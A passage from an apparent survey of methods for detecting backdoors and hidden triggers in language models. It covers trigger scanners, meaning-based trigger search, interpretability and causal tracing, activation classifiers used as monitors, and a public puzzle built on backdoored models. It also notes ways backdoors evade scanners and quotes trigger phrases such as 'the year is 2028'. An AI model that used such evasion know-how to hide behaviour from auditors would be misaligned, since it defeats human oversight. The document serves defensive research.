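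For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also recovered a working trigger in most of the six models with the insecure-code backdoor. The result on clean models is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner with a 21% false-positive rate would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, particularly if the attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger. The scanner also depends on the model having learned the backdoor from examples. If someone edited the weights directly, there may be no memorized examples to recover.

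### Triggers defined by meaning

When the trigger is an idea instead of a fixed string, leaked text may contain no recurring string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for finding prompts close to the trigger in meaning. For a copy of the deployment-tag backdoor, the method's top group of results contained phrases such as "you are now deployed". For a backdoor triggered by two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it found prompts about playing an archaic character. None of these prompts set off the hidden behavior, but an auditor could use them to decide where to look.

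In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" when the auditor already knows the hidden behavior. They searched for a change to the model's internal values that produces the behavior without the trigger. To interpret the change, they compared it with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal values into components that are easier to understand. Their method resembles ABS, which sets a neuron's output and then looks for an input. Their method recovered the triggers of simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

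Recognizing a trigger and acting on it may be separate steps inside a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters continue English text in French or German. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, yet changing those features didn't necessarily change the language. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and activating some of them caused it without the trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, also uses causal tests to trace backdoors to a model's internal components. An auditor who finds a feature that responds to the trigger may therefore still not have found what produces the behavior.

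It is easier to detect the hidden behavior as it begins. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal values to distinguish triggered from normal behavior, with a score above 0.99 where guessing scores 0.5. Some of them learned to do this from general contrasts that didn't involve the trigger. These classifiers can monitor a model in use, but they can't find the trigger beforehand because they detect the behavior only once a triggered prompt arrives.

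*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) investigates whether different backdoors share an internal mechanism, which could allow one detector to cover many of them. It notes that triggers remain hard to detect when they vary or depend on general features of the text.

Hidden triggers can be hard to find even with full access to the weights. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and gave entrants the complete weights. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon recounts that their team first tried varied random prompts, which didn't work.

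A search for a backdoor may instead find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training and also exist for models without a backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared techniques on a benchmark of several kinds of backdoor, including one designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag tampered models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor, and jailbreaks were the more likely find. However, the internal changes associated with backdoors differed consistently from those behind untriggered bad behavior, which might eventually help auditors distinguish the two.
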